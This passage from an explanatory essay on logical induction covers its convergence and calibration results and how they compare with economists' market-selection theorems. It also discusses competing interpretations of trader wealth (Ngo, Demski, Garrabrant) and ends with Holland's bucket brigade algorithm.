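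They also object that logical induction takes its axioms for granted. Its deductive process determines which worlds remain plausible, so a trader who bets against the axioms can only lose, even if the axioms are a poor choice. They would like a market in which formal theories earn trust by making money.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results by describing a trader that would profit from a particular flaw in the prices. Since no efficient trader can exploit the prices, the flaw can't persist. These results apply to every logical inductor, not just the one their algorithm produces.

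*Logical Induction* shows that the price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise exploit the prices. If a price kept moving below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, though it must never hold more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would profit each time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the prices. The long-run prices are also coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

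An algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 also has coherent long-run prices. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of logical induction is its timely learning, meaning that its beliefs become reasonable well before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program can write one sentence for each day, and all of the sentences are theorems. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if proving it takes vastly longer than n days. For example, if a slow program outputs 0 or 1 on every input, a logical inductor learns to expect this for each new input long before anyone could run the program on it. The prices of "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" for the nth input also come to add up to almost $1 by day n.

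If no efficient method can predict which sentences in a sequence are true, their price settles at the fraction that are true. For example, if digits far into π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The calibration result concerns sentences that the axioms can decide. Suppose the price of the day's sentence falls in some range, say 75 to 85 cents, on infinitely many days. If the fraction of those days' sentences that are true converges, its limit lies within that range.

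The fraction of sentences that are true may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group are true if a certain unpredictable digit of π is even, and false if it is odd, so 50 cents is a reasonable price for each one. But the last complete group always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the fraction that are true keeps swinging between about 90% or more and about 10% or less. A stronger result holds if an efficient program can find out whether earlier sentences were true before the reasoner has to price the next one. The average gap between the prices and the truth then tends to zero.

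### No useful guarantee of speed

These results describe what happens eventually, which may be extremely late. The proof of timely learning uses a trader that buys a theorem for less than, say, 95 cents and waits for the deductive process to prove it before buying another. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 10^n. The trader buys the first sentence on day 1 and collects on day 10. It then buys the tenth sentence and collects on day ten billion. Its third bet pays off on a day whose number is 1 followed by ten billion zeros, bringing its total profit to more than 15 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes the proof easy. They note that cleverer traders would profit sooner but give no useful estimate of how much sooner.

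The criterion also does not restrict prices on any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's day 23 prices to zero and left the other days unchanged, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The same is true after any finite number of such changes, so no one could tell from a finite record of a reasoner's prices whether the reasoner meets the criterion.

A general speed guarantee is impossible for any logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that threshold if the sentence is a theorem. A program could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses one of these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. The price of any other sentence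 converges to less than $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice, because it simulates an ever-growing list of traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical ideal. They suggest that a version limited to a narrow subject, with simple traders and approximate prices, might learn logical patterns well, but they do not test this.

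## Which market results hold for logical induction

A market selection theorem identifies which trader ends up with the money. The logical induction criterion only rules out exploitation of the market by efficiently computable traders, so it does not establish which traders survive or whether the richest ones are accurate.

Suppose 60% of the sentences in a long list are true, and no efficient program can tell which. In the economists' market, trader C, who puts each sentence's chance at 60%, ends up with all the money. If a logical inductor already prices each sentence at 60 cents, C never bets and finishes with the money it started with. A trader that made $5 from one mispriced sentence in the first week and then stopped betting would finish ahead of C.

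### The conditions compared

| Condition in the economists' results | In logical induction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traders reinvest their winnings | Not needed | A trader can exploit prices with bets of a fixed size |
| Traders consume at suitable rates | Not needed | Traders never spend money |
| Attitudes to risk stay within limits | Not needed | Only the bounds on losses and gains count |
| The market is complete | Met for any finite set of sentences | Traders can bet on combinations of sentences |
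| Every bet settles | Not needed for coherence, but needed for accuracy | Unsettled shares have a value in each plausible world |
| Traders take prices as given | Not needed | The limit on gains covers traders who try to move prices |
| The set of traders is fixed and finite | Not met | A new trader joins every day |
| One trader is correct | Met in a weaker form | For each lasting error that an efficient program can detect, some trader bets against it |

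In the Kelly markets, accurate traders grow richer because their gains compound, but exploitation doesn't depend on compounding. A trader that never holds more than one share and gains a tenth of a cent a day exploits the prices, just as one that doubles its money every day does.

Consumption and risk don't matter in logical induction because the traders are programs with no use for money. B could outlast C by spending less, but a program on the list spends nothing, and budgets limit the damage from programs that bet recklessly. But without impatience, a dollar gained ten billion days from now counts as much as one gained today, so prices can meet the criterion and still take ten billion days to improve.

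Ben kept his money despite a false belief about snow because no contract paid differently for snow and rain. A logical inductor prices both sentences and every combination of them, so a trader with more accurate beliefs could bet on the difference. The market is therefore complete for any finite set of sentences. But no finite portfolio can pick out a single plausible world, because a world assigns true or false to infinitely many sentences.

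The assumption that bets eventually settle is harder to drop. Valuing shares by their payoffs in plausible worlds is enough to make long-run prices coherent, but the theorems about calibration and statistical patterns cover only sentences that the axioms can decide. Two logical inductors can converge to different prices on an undecidable sentence, and no later proof will establish which price was better.

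Slow settlement is less of a problem. In the earlier example of sentences grouped by unpredictable digits of π, the fraction that are true never converges, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices still approach 50 cents. Their theorem uses only bets spaced far enough apart for the earlier ones to settle first.

Traders in the economists' models ignore their own effect on the price. In the definition of a logical inductor, the reasoner trades any quantity at the posted price, so trades have no effect on that price. Inside the algorithm, traders' formulas do influence prices, but a trader designed to manipulate prices is also a program on the list, so the same limit applies to its winnings.

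The economists' results can fail when there are infinitely many traders. In Massari's urn example, a continuum of unskilled traders could drive out the skilled ones. The set of efficient programs is also infinite, but it is countable, so each trader can have a positive weight and misses only a finite number of days by joining late.

### The log-loss guarantee carries over

In a Kelly market, the price's total log loss exceeds any trader's by at most a constant, because no trader can win more than all the money. This result has a close counterpart in logical induction, where the algorithm also limits what each trader can win.

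Suppose that sentences settle one at a time, that an efficient program can find out how each one settled before the next is priced, and that prices stay between 1 and 99 cents. A Kelly bettor with efficiently computed forecasts is then a valid trader. If it starts with $1, its wealth after any number of sentences is

e^(inductor's total loss − bettor's total loss).

This bettor can't lose more than its dollar, so if its wealth grew without limit, it would exploit the prices. A logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so the inductor's total log loss exceeds the bettor's by at most a constant.

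We can calculate the constant for the algorithm from the limit on each trader's winnings. For trader number 100 with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2^101 dollars, whose logarithm is about 71. The inductor's excess loss, measured from the day this trader joins, is therefore at most about 71 points, or 0.007 points per sentence over 10,000 sentences.

A useful program is unlikely to appear as early as number 100 on the list. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and ordinary software is far longer. A program at position 10^30 might not join for 10^30 days, and the constant would then be about as large.

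### A sequence that is true 60% of the time

Suppose both kinds of market price the same sequence of decidable sentences, 60% of which are true. Suppose also that the sequence is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different long-run fraction of true sentences.

Suppose a series of $1 contracts pays out 60% of the time, with no pattern that traders can exploit. If the only traders are two Kelly bettors, A, who believes the chance is 70%, and B, who believes it is 50%, the price drifts to 50 cents. A logical inductor's price approaches 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by constructing a trader that would profit if a gap between the price and 60 cents persisted.

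Suppose the price kept returning to 50 cents. The trader buys shares when the price is well below 60 cents and buys fewer as it approaches 60, so that its orders change continuously with the price. It never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, so it must check which of the sentences it bet on have been decided by the deductive process. This check may be slow, so the trader spends only a limited number of steps on it each day and treats a sentence as unsettled until the check finishes. This delays its purchases but never stops them permanently.

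After buying 1,000 shares at 50 cents, the trader has spent $500 and collected about $600. Early bad luck can cost it only a limited amount, because the fraction of its purchases that turn out to be true must approach 60%. In general, if the price keeps falling more than ε below the true frequency, the trader's net worth is eventually at least

(ε/4) × number of shares bought − 1.

The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader would exploit the prices. A similar trader sells if the price keeps rising above 60 cents.

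This trader has the number 60% built in. It didn't have to discover the frequency, because the list contains a program for every fraction. In this respect, the logical inductor succeeds for the same reason as a Kelly market that includes C. But the economists must assume C is present, whereas the list of all efficient programs is certain to include such a trader.

### What happens with a finite list

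No real system can run every efficient program as a trader. With a finite list of traders, the algorithm still limits each trader's winnings, but prices can be wrong in any way those traders fail to exploit.

Suppose A and B are the only traders on the list, and each bets by Kelly's rule. The market maker then finds the same prices as in the economists' market, and B ends up with nearly all the wealth. At 50 cents, B places no net bet, while A's wealth shrinks by about 0.25% per sentence. Neither trader exploits the price, so the price can stay at 50 cents forever.

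The result changes if A and B place bets that don't grow with their wealth. Suppose that at price x, A orders 0.7 − x shares and B orders 0.5 − x. A gains on average at any fixed price below 60 cents, and B gains on average at any fixed price above it. 60 cents is the only fixed price at which neither gains. So requiring that neither trader exploit the prices is more useful here than selection by wealth, even though there are only two traders and both are wrong. The requirement works for much the same reason that very small Kelly bets kept the price near the truth.

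Like those small bets, this remedy works only if there are errors in opposite directions. Even then, A and B can't correct a price of 60 cents if the sentences alternate in a simple pattern that neither tracks. Someone who builds a reasoner from a limited set of programs therefore has to ask again, as the economists did, whether any trader or combination of traders knows enough to correct the price.

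### Can any inexploitable prices come from a market?

The algorithm shows that a market of budgeted traders can produce inexploitable prices. John Wentworth has argued the converse, that for any inexploitable prices, some market of budgeted traders produces them.

The argument starts with one trader, T, and a sequence of prices that T cannot exploit. It then adds a second trader, M, who always places the opposite order. If T buys three shares, M sells three. Their orders cancel, so the market clears at the given prices.

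Without budgets, this would work for any prices. Suppose the reasoner prices every sentence in the 60% sequence at 50 cents, and T buys one share of each. M loses about 10 cents a sentence, so a budget of $100 lasts about 1,000 sentences, after which nobody takes the other side of T's orders. But if T can't exploit the prices, its budgeted gains have an upper limit, and so do M's losses, so some finite budget lets M trade forever.

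To include every efficient trader, M takes the opposite side of all their budgeted orders combined. A limit on the total budget isn't quite enough for this step. If trader k can gain up to 4^k dollars and has a weight of 2^(−k), its weighted gains can reach 2^k dollars, and the total over all traders may be unbounded. Choosing weights that shrink fast enough for the particular prices repairs the argument. Such weights exist because each trader's gains are limited, but they may not be computable.

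A smaller gap is that exactly opposite orders cancel at every price, so the market would clear at any prices, not only the given ones. M can fix this by also buying a few shares when the price is below the given one and selling a few when it is above. This extra order is zero at the given price, so it costs nothing there.

Wentworth compares the result to theorems in decision theory showing that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing a utility function. Similarly, a reasoner with inexploitable beliefs can be described as a market, even if the reasoner contains no traders.

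But we can infer little about wealth from the description. M's orders come from the prices that the argument is meant to explain, and M need not be efficient, accurate or even computable. It may need far more money than all the other traders combined, and may lose much of it. So the argument gives no reason to think that the rich traders in such a market are the ones with good beliefs.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

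The same method can forecast ordinary observations. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considers a forecaster who sees an endless sequence of observations and suspects that it follows one or more incomplete models. An incomplete model can describe some features of the sequence and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

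For example, suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The incomplete model "even bits repeat" includes every distribution with this property, whatever probabilities that distribution assigns to the odd bits.

A Bayesian with a short list of complete models can miss such a pattern. Suppose the odd bits are fair coin tosses. One of the Bayesian's models includes the repetition but gives each odd bit a 99% chance of being 1. The other treats every bit as a fair toss. For each pair of bits, the first model loses an average of 1.61 points compared with the truth, and the second loses 0.69. The Bayesian comes to trust the second model and gives every repeated bit a probability of 50%, although the first model predicted those bits perfectly.

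A trader in a market can bet on the even bits and ignore the odd ones. If the price of a repetition stayed at 50 cents, this trader would win every bet. Kosoy proves that for any countable set of incomplete models, one forecasting method converges to every model in the set that the true process satisfies. The forecaster in *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets* is a "dominant" market, built for a suitable set of traders. Here, a market dominates a trader if the trader can't exploit it; the term doesn't refer to a trader's share of the wealth.

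The convergence happens with probability 1 in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one forecast into another. Two sequences are close if they agree for a long time before they differ, so errors about the distant future matter little. A classical theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a stronger convergence for Bayesians with complete models, which covers every event, however remote. Kosoy's forecaster lacks this precision about remote events, but it can learn part of a process without a model of the whole.

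*New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, presents it as evidence that logical induction's methods are useful outside logic. Observations also remove the problem of bets that never settle, since each new bit settles the bets on it. Computation is still a problem, because the forecaster must find a single set of prices that none of its traders can exploit. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* suggests turning this search into convex optimization, for which fast methods exist. The natural measure of distance from an incomplete model isn't smooth enough for the simplest version, so it would have to be smoothed or handled with methods that work on non-smooth functions.

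### Is the criterion too strong?

One objection to logical induction is that a sensible reasoner with limited time would not meet its criterion. The binary digits of π look random, and knowing the first 99 doesn't help anyone guess the hundredth. A sensible reasoner might notice this and assign 50% to each sentence of the form "the nth binary digit of π is 1" until it had some reason to calculate the digit. A logical inductor can't do this, because a polynomial-time program can calculate the nth digit and bet on it. The nth sentence's price on day n must therefore approach $1 when the digit is 1 and $0 when it is 0.

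A logical inductor must learn a sequence on time only if some program can calculate it in polynomial time. Some versions of the objection go further and mistakenly extend this requirement to every computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues consider decimal digits of π whose positions grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which soon produces numbers too large to write out. If no efficient method predicts those digits, a logical inductor eventually prices sentences about them by frequency, as a sensible reasoner would.

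The requirement is still very demanding, because the reasoner must do more computation than any of the traders. No logical inductor whose axioms can describe computations runs in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could simulate it and learn each day's prices in advance. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly if its price that day is below 50 cents. The trader could work out which of these sentences were true, so the prices of the true ones would have to approach $1 and the prices of the false ones would have to approach zero. This is impossible, because the true ones are all priced below 50 cents and the false ones at 50 cents or more.

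The reasoner has limits, but they are much looser than its traders' limits. It also cannot decide that a digit of π isn't worth calculating. The logical induction criterion applies equally to every efficient pattern, whereas a person with an hour to spare would spend it on questions that mattered.

Several proposals would weaken the criterion. One would limit traders' time, for example to a fixed multiple of n² steps on day n. If the traders had too little time to calculate the digits of π and couldn't otherwise predict them, the price would approach 50 cents. Another would allow only traders with short programs, so that the reasoner learns simple patterns and ignores contrived ones. This wouldn't help with π, because the program that calculates its digits is short.

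The list could also stop after some number of traders, with simpler programs first. The limits on those traders' winnings would still hold, and the reasoner could run with far less computation. This is the most practical proposal, but it brings back the errors that a finite list can't correct.

A different complaint is that the criterion excludes beliefs that look ideal. A logical inductor's prices approach coherent limits, but if a reasoner could post those limits from the first day, an efficient trader could exploit them. A relaxed criterion can allow such constant prices. According to unpublished work, however, any single method that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, so relaxing it would make little difference to a reasoner that doesn't know in advance what will be proved.

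## What a trader's wealth can mean inside a reasoner

The logical induction criterion limits how much traders can win, but doesn't assign a meaning to their wealth. Someone who models a mind as a market may still want to interpret a trader's wealth. It could represent the probability that the trader's hypothesis is true, the degree to which its model of the world is true, or its share of influence over what the mind believes.

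### Wealth as the probability of a hypothesis

For Kelly bettors, wealth shares equal the posterior probabilities of the traders' hypotheses under Bayes' rule. This holds even if a trader revises its forecasts in ways that violate Bayes' rule, because its round-by-round forecasts multiply into a probability for the whole sequence of outcomes, and its wealth depends only on that probability. The result requires that each trader forecast everything the market prices and that at most one of the hypotheses can be true.

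The arbitrage trader in the market on a slow program's output doesn't meet the first condition, because it doesn't predict whether the program will output 0 or 1. Its closest thing to a hypothesis is that the program will output one or the other, which is certain once someone has proved it. Yet if the two prices already add up to $1, the trader earns nothing and may stay poor forever.

Abram Demski's parable *The Bayesian Tyrant* (2020) is about a trader of this kind. A king sets up a betting hall for advice, and a man called the Fool gets rich there by exploiting differences between the hall's odds and a tavern's. After the king closes the tavern's market, the Fool records how often the hall is right. Events given a 90% chance by the hall's odds happen about 85% of the time, so he bets against them. With Kelly bets at those odds, his money would grow by about 1.2% a bet and more than triple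 after 100 bets. His wealth is evidence that the hall's prices were wrong, even though he knows nothing about grain or weather that the other traders don't.

The king then requires every trader to register a probability distribution and change it only by Bayes' rule. Most traders leave, and the Fool keeps winning by updating on numbers that the excluded gamblers post on a tree. Demski sees no reason why traders who follow Bayes' rule should win in an open market, though one might expect them to. On a mathematical question, a trader can improve its forecast by thinking, without observing anything new.

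Traders who know about only one subject cause a different problem. Suppose one Kelly bettor knows the true chance of rain each day, and another knows the true chance that a train will be late. They start with equal wealth, and each accepts any market price on the other's subject. Each therefore sets the price on their own subject, and both prices are correct from the start. Neither ever makes a net bet, so each keeps half of the money forever. If wealth were the probability of being right, each would have a 50% chance, although both are right about everything they have a view on.

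We can restore the exact reading by giving each trader a larger hypothesis, made up of the trader's forecasts on its own subject and the market's prices on everything else. In this example, the two larger hypotheses make identical predictions, so no evidence could favour either. But such a hypothesis no longer describes the world on its own, because its predictions depend on who else is trading.

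### Wealth as a model's degree of truth

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo prefers a different reading. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argued that an ideal reasoner should assign values between true and false, and should reason with whole models instead of single propositions. One commenter replied that such values make almost no progress on the problems Ngo raised. Another defended them as a step in the right direction, because everyday statements have vague meanings. For example, someone who asks whether there is water in the fridge means something drinkable, not the moisture in a lettuce.

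Ngo had criticized logical induction for attaching probabilities to propositions. He withdrew the criticism in 2026 because he had noticed that the method also attaches wealth to traders. He considers wealth something like a degree of truth, and traders something like models. He thinks traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. A theory of tides doesn't have to predict elections, two theories about different subjects can both be true, and at any time nobody has yet thought of most theories. A standard Bayesian assumes that the truth is already among the hypotheses, but a scientist's main difficulty is usually thinking of any theory that fits.

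Ngo also lists difficulties with his proposal, including that theories don't compete for truth the way traders compete for wealth. If a mostly true theory's money were split equally among ten slightly different versions of it, each version would be about as true as the original but have a tenth of its wealth.

Probabilities have this property too. If a Bayesian divides the hypothesis "the coin lands heads about 60% of the time" into ten narrower ones, each gets only part of the original probability. This is harmless because the ten are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to the original. Degrees of truth don't add up this way, since ten nearly true theories are not ten times as true as one. So the objection counts against reading wealth as truth, but not against the first reading. Ngo considers measuring the wealth of clusters of similar traders, but says the same problem then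 arises one level up.

A trader's growth is a better measure than its share. In the coin market with A, B and C, trader C's share grew by a factor of 2.42 over 100 tosses. If ten copies of C had split its starting money, each copy's share would have grown by the same factor. But growth depends on the competition. If C had made the same forecasts but started with 90% of the money, with A and B holding 5% each, its share would have risen to 98.7%, a factor of only 1.10.

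Ngo's second worry is that traders get rich by disagreeing with the consensus, so contrarians might out-earn conformists who are more often right. This can happen even among Kelly bettors. Suppose ten statements are all true. The conformist gives nine of them 55% and the last one 10%, and the contrarian gives the nine 45% and the last one 90%. The contrarian is on the wrong side of 50% nine times but ends up about 1.5 times as rich as the conformist. This is arguably fair, because the conformist's one error was much worse than any of the contrarian's, and the contrarian's total log loss is lower.

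The worry is justified in logical induction, where traders choose their own bet sizes. A contrarian who believes 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents can profit from bets of a fixed size, while a conformist who accepts the price earns nothing despite being closer to the truth. Full Kelly bets would ruin the same contrarian. Whether the trader with the better model ends up richer therefore depends on how traders turn models into bets.

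Ngo would like a proof that almost all the wealth goes to traders with one strategy, such as Kelly betting. Economists have a theorem of this kind for markets where everyone reinvests and someone bets according to the true odds, but there is none for logical induction. Ngo expects the biggest winners to be traders whose models contain insights that others lack, but the logical induction algorithm caps every trader's winnings.

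### Theories that arrive after the evidence

Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Most people count that explanation in favour of Einstein's theory. But in a market, the price of "Mercury's orbit shifts by this amount" would already have been close to $1, so a trader who used general relativity could have made little money by buying it.

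A Bayesian can check how well a new theory would have predicted old facts. Suppose a theory gives 90% to events that everyone else puts at 50%, and is right nine times out of ten. If it enters a Kelly market with a thousandth of the money and gets credit only for new events, it needs about 19 of them to match everyone else's combined wealth. If it also gets credit for 100 old events that it fits equally well, the odds immediately favor it over the rest of the market by about ten trillion to one.

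Such credit may be undeserved. Demski gives the example of a friend who explains every stock market movement by saying "I saw that coming". Similarly, a theory's inventor may have chosen it because it fits the known facts. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that treats every program as a hypothesis, guards against this by halving a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length. If someone merely writes the known facts into a program, the added length lowers its probability by about the same factor as predicting those facts raises it. In the example above, if the theory was one of a million equally likely candidates, it should start with a millionth of the weight. The old evidence would still leave it ahead by about ten billion to one.

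Scientists can't measure a theory's complexity in bits. Ngo observes that they give some weight to old evidence and much more to successful predictions. One commenter on his proposal suggests that this helps them cope with having only a very inaccurate measure of simplicity. If nobody can tell how many special assumptions a theory contains, it is safer to test it on facts that its inventor couldn't have known.

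Ngo thinks that giving a late trader credit for the past would mean rerunning the whole market, because its bets would have changed the prices. Kelly bettors with their own forecasts don't require a rerun. The price cancels when we compare two traders' wealth, so the newcomer's fair share follows from its starting weight and the probability it gives to past outcomes. But traders in logical induction can respond to prices in any way, so a newcomer's bets could have changed everyone else's.

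A corrected theory faces the same problem. If a trader has a thousand true beliefs and one false one, a corrected version enters the market as a new trader and gets no credit for the thousand. Ngo suggests letting traders donate money to or invest in one another, though he isn't sure whether this would add anything important or only detail that the original theory was right to leave out.

Demski reports a suggestion by the researcher Sam Eisenstat that needs no new rules. A trader can act as a patron by describing in advance a method of finding theories and betting that whatever the method finds will do well. If the early bets pay off, the patron has money to stake on a later theory that so far explains only old facts. The patron can be a single program that runs each new theory inside itself, so the list of all efficient traders already includes many patrons. For example, one patron might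 support any short theory that fits at least 100 known facts.

This works only for methods that someone can state explicitly beforehand and check afterwards. A patron must also earn its first money from new predictions, so old evidence helps a theory only after similar theories have succeeded.

### Do arbitrary starting weights make wealth meaningless?

A reply to Ngo argues that wealth means little in logical induction. The algorithm's starting weights halve with each place down the list of traders and each extra dollar of budget, but the order of the list is arbitrary, and any computable order that includes every efficient trader would also produce a logical inductor. The algorithm also has to run each trader from the day it joins, however badly it has done, so it never saves computation by dropping traders that fail.

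The first part of this is true of the starting weights, but wealth also depends on later earnings, which the budget rules count as money a trader can risk. Suppose a trader places an order that could lose $10. If it has no earnings, its copies with budgets below $10 can carry out only part of the order, and the weighted total over all its copies is about 20% of the order. If it has already made a secure $9 through small bets, even the copy with a $1 budget can afford the whole order, so the total is 100% and the trader is five times as influential.

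The starting weight still matters. Moving the trader from tenth to twentieth on the list would divide the effect of all its orders by 1,024 but raise the limit on its winnings by the same factor. In either position, the winnings of any one copy, multiplied by its weight, can't exceed $3. A trader far down the list can therefore become as important as one near the top, but it may take far longer.

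Bayesian starting probabilities are also partly arbitrary, but few people conclude that posterior probabilities mean nothing. Bayes' rule fixes how evidence changes the probabilities, so we can separate the effect of the evidence from that of the starting point. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader's earnings depend on its accuracy, the size of its bets, when it joined and what mistakes the prices happened to contain, so two traders with the same opinions can have very different earnings.

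Wealth also doesn't determine a trader's influence over a particular belief. Suppose only one trader has an opinion about a sentence, and it orders 0.8 − x shares at price x. The price ends up at about 80 cents even if the algorithm divides the order by a thousand, because no one trades against it. If a second trader orders 3 × (0.5 − x) shares and both orders have the same weight, the price is 57.5 cents, three quarters of the way from the first opinion to the second. The second trader has more influence because it trades more, whichever of them is richer. In this market, wealth limits how much influence a trader can have.

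### Hypotheses that own part of the money

Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, has defended a version of the third reading, in which hypotheses deserve influence in proportion to their weight. He imagines having $100 and the chance to bet at even money on a coin that he believes has a 60% chance of heads. To maximize his expected money, he should bet everything on heads. He suggests instead imagining two possible selves, one in a world where the coin shows heads and one in a world where it shows tails. The first owns $60, the second owns $40, and each bets all of it on the world it is in. The $40 bet on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

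The advantage appears when several people bet. A friend also has $100 but puts the chance of heads at 10%. Marge has $200 and thinks Garrabrant and the friend are equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance at 35%. The coin lands heads, and they all bet again on the next toss.

| | Garrabrant | Friend | The two together | Marge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
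| First bet | $20 on heads | $80 on tails | $60 on tails | $60 on tails |
| Money after heads | $120 | $20 | $140 | $140 |
| Second bet | $24 on heads | $16 on tails | $8 on heads | $8 on heads |

Marge, who updates by Bayes' rule, always bets as the pair does, so we can describe the pair equally well as two bettors or as one person with two hypotheses. If everyone instead staked all their money on the side they thought likelier, Marge would bet $200 on tails, while the pair's bets would cancel out. The result would depend on how the bettors were grouped, as it does when a party's majority decides how all its members vote.

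The argument also covers bets that aren't fair. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents for each dollar staked. If the two selves bet separately, Garrabrant ends up with $117 after heads and $78 after tails, and wastes money by betting against himself. He proposes that the selves bargain using John Nash's rule for dividing gains fairly, which here amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. The best single bet is then $17.89 on heads, which leaves $117 after heads and $82.11 after tails, so one self gains and the other loses nothing.

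Proportional betting lowers Garrabrant's expected wealth. With the original fair odds, staking everything would give him an expected $120, while the $20 bet gives him $104. He accepts the lower figure because staking everything would leave one of his selves with nothing. His argument is strongest for mutually exclusive possibilities, where each has an obvious share. An arbitrage trader or a trader that specializes in trains has no probability that could determine how much wealth it should have.

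Garrabrant also allows influence to differ deliberately from credence. Someone who bets half the Kelly amount in effect gives half their money to their own view and half to the market's. They restore that division after every bet, even if they keep winning by betting on their own view. He describes this as a subsidy for deferring to others, which is reasonable for someone who doubts their own ability to update correctly.

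### Evidence as a very rich trader

In logical induction, traders' bets and the proofs that settle them are different kinds of thing. Demski has explored markets without this distinction or built-in rules of logic. In these markets, traders buy and sell goods priced between $0 and $1, and nothing needs to settle. A trader's net worth is the value of its holdings at current prices.

*Market Logic II* examines what logic would emerge from the contracts a market maker could offer without risk in such a market. "Not G" is a contract worth $1 minus the price of G. "G or H" pays whichever of the two is worth more, and "G and H" pays whichever is worth less. If G costs 70 cents, "not G" is worth 30 cents, "G or not G" is worth 70 cents, and "G and not G" is worth 30 cents. Under classical logic, "G or not G" would be worth $1 and "G and not G" would be worth nothing. A second kind of "or" pays the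 sum of the two prices up to $1, which makes "G or not G" worth $1. But it also makes "G or G" worth $1, although G costs only 70 cents.

*Market Logic II* objects that Dutch book arguments often assume their conclusions. The usual argument that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1 works only if one of the two bets is sure to pay. Demski tentatively calls the new logic a logic of vagueness, suited to ideas that nobody has yet made precise. It is close to what Ngo wanted in 2024, but its degrees of truth are prices, not traders' wealth.

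Demski expects rational traders to dominate this market eventually. The economists' results give little support for that, because those results depend on bets that settle. If other traders push up the price of a good for no reason, whoever foresees the rise gets rich, and the price may never be corrected.

Demski's account of evidence brings back something like settlement. The judge of a betting market can be seen as a trader with unlimited money who offers to buy every winning contract for $1 and sell every losing one for nothing. In logical induction, the deductive process plays this part. Weaker evidence is a trader with less money or a less extreme price. For example, a trader might buy simple statements because they are often true. Demski compares such traders to collectors, who buy things for their own sake, whereas investors try to predict what others will pay. Most traders are a mixture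 of the two, so evidence and prediction differ by degree.

Unlimited money is safe only for a trader that never changes its prices. If such a trader kept moving a price between 10 and 90 cents, anyone else could buy at 10 and sell at 90, turning $1 into about $3.5 billion in ten rounds. Two unlimited traders that disagree are just as unsafe. If one always pays 5 cents a share for a statement and the other gives shares away because the statement has been refuted, everyone else can take the free shares and sell them for 5 cents each, without limit.

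A consistent trader can still be wrong, and what happens then depends on whether that trader settles the bets itself. Suppose a Kelly bettor with 99.9% of the money believes a coin is fair, while C has the rest and knows that heads comes up 60% of the time. If independent observations settle the bets, C's wealth typically catches up after about 340 tosses.

Now suppose a camera with unlimited money settles bets on rain. It rains on 60% of days, and the camera reports rain on all of those days and on a fifth of the dry ones, or 68% of days in total. If one Kelly bettor forecasts 68% and another correctly forecasts 60%, the correct forecaster's wealth relative to the other's halves about every 51 days and falls to roughly a millionth after 1,000 days. Each trader's wealth now measures how well that trader predicts the camera's reports, so under any of the three readings, the mind would trust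 the wrong trader.

Giving the camera limited money would let a rain gauge or a neighbour's report push the price back. Demski believes that AI systems will need something like this for questions where the available feedback is no more reliable than the reasoning it is supposed to check. But someone must then decide how much money each source of evidence starts with. A commenter applied this point to philosophy, where Demski suggests treating intuitions as this weaker kind of evidence. The commenter argued that philosophy has nothing like the proofs that eventually correct a bad starting point in mathematics, so people who start with different intuitions may never agree, even on questions that have a right answer.

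## How wealth can decide which trader acts

In the markets described so far, traders bet on what is true, and the prices serve as a reasoner's beliefs. A reasoner also has to act, and wealth can help decide which program chooses the next action if programs pay for that right. The main difficulty is getting the money from a reward to the programs that made it possible, since the reward may arrive long after they acted.

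### Rules that pay their suppliers

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a system of if-then rules that post messages to one another. Each rule has a strength, which works like wealth. When several rules fit the current situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, and rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages made it eligible. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

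Suppose three rules always act one after another. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, and the last one brings in a reward of 50. On the first run, the last rule pays 10 and collects 50, so its strength rises to 140. On the second run, it pays 14 to the middle rule, which pays 10 itself and so gains 4. The first rule makes no profit until the third run, when it gains 0.4. If the runs continue, all three strengths approach 500, where each rule pays and receives 50.

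Credit therefore takes about n runs to reach a rule that acts n steps before the reward. Holland's remedy is a general rule, such as "going home", that stays active throughout a plan. This rule gets a share of the reward on arrival, so the next time the plan begins, it pays more to the rule that started the plan.

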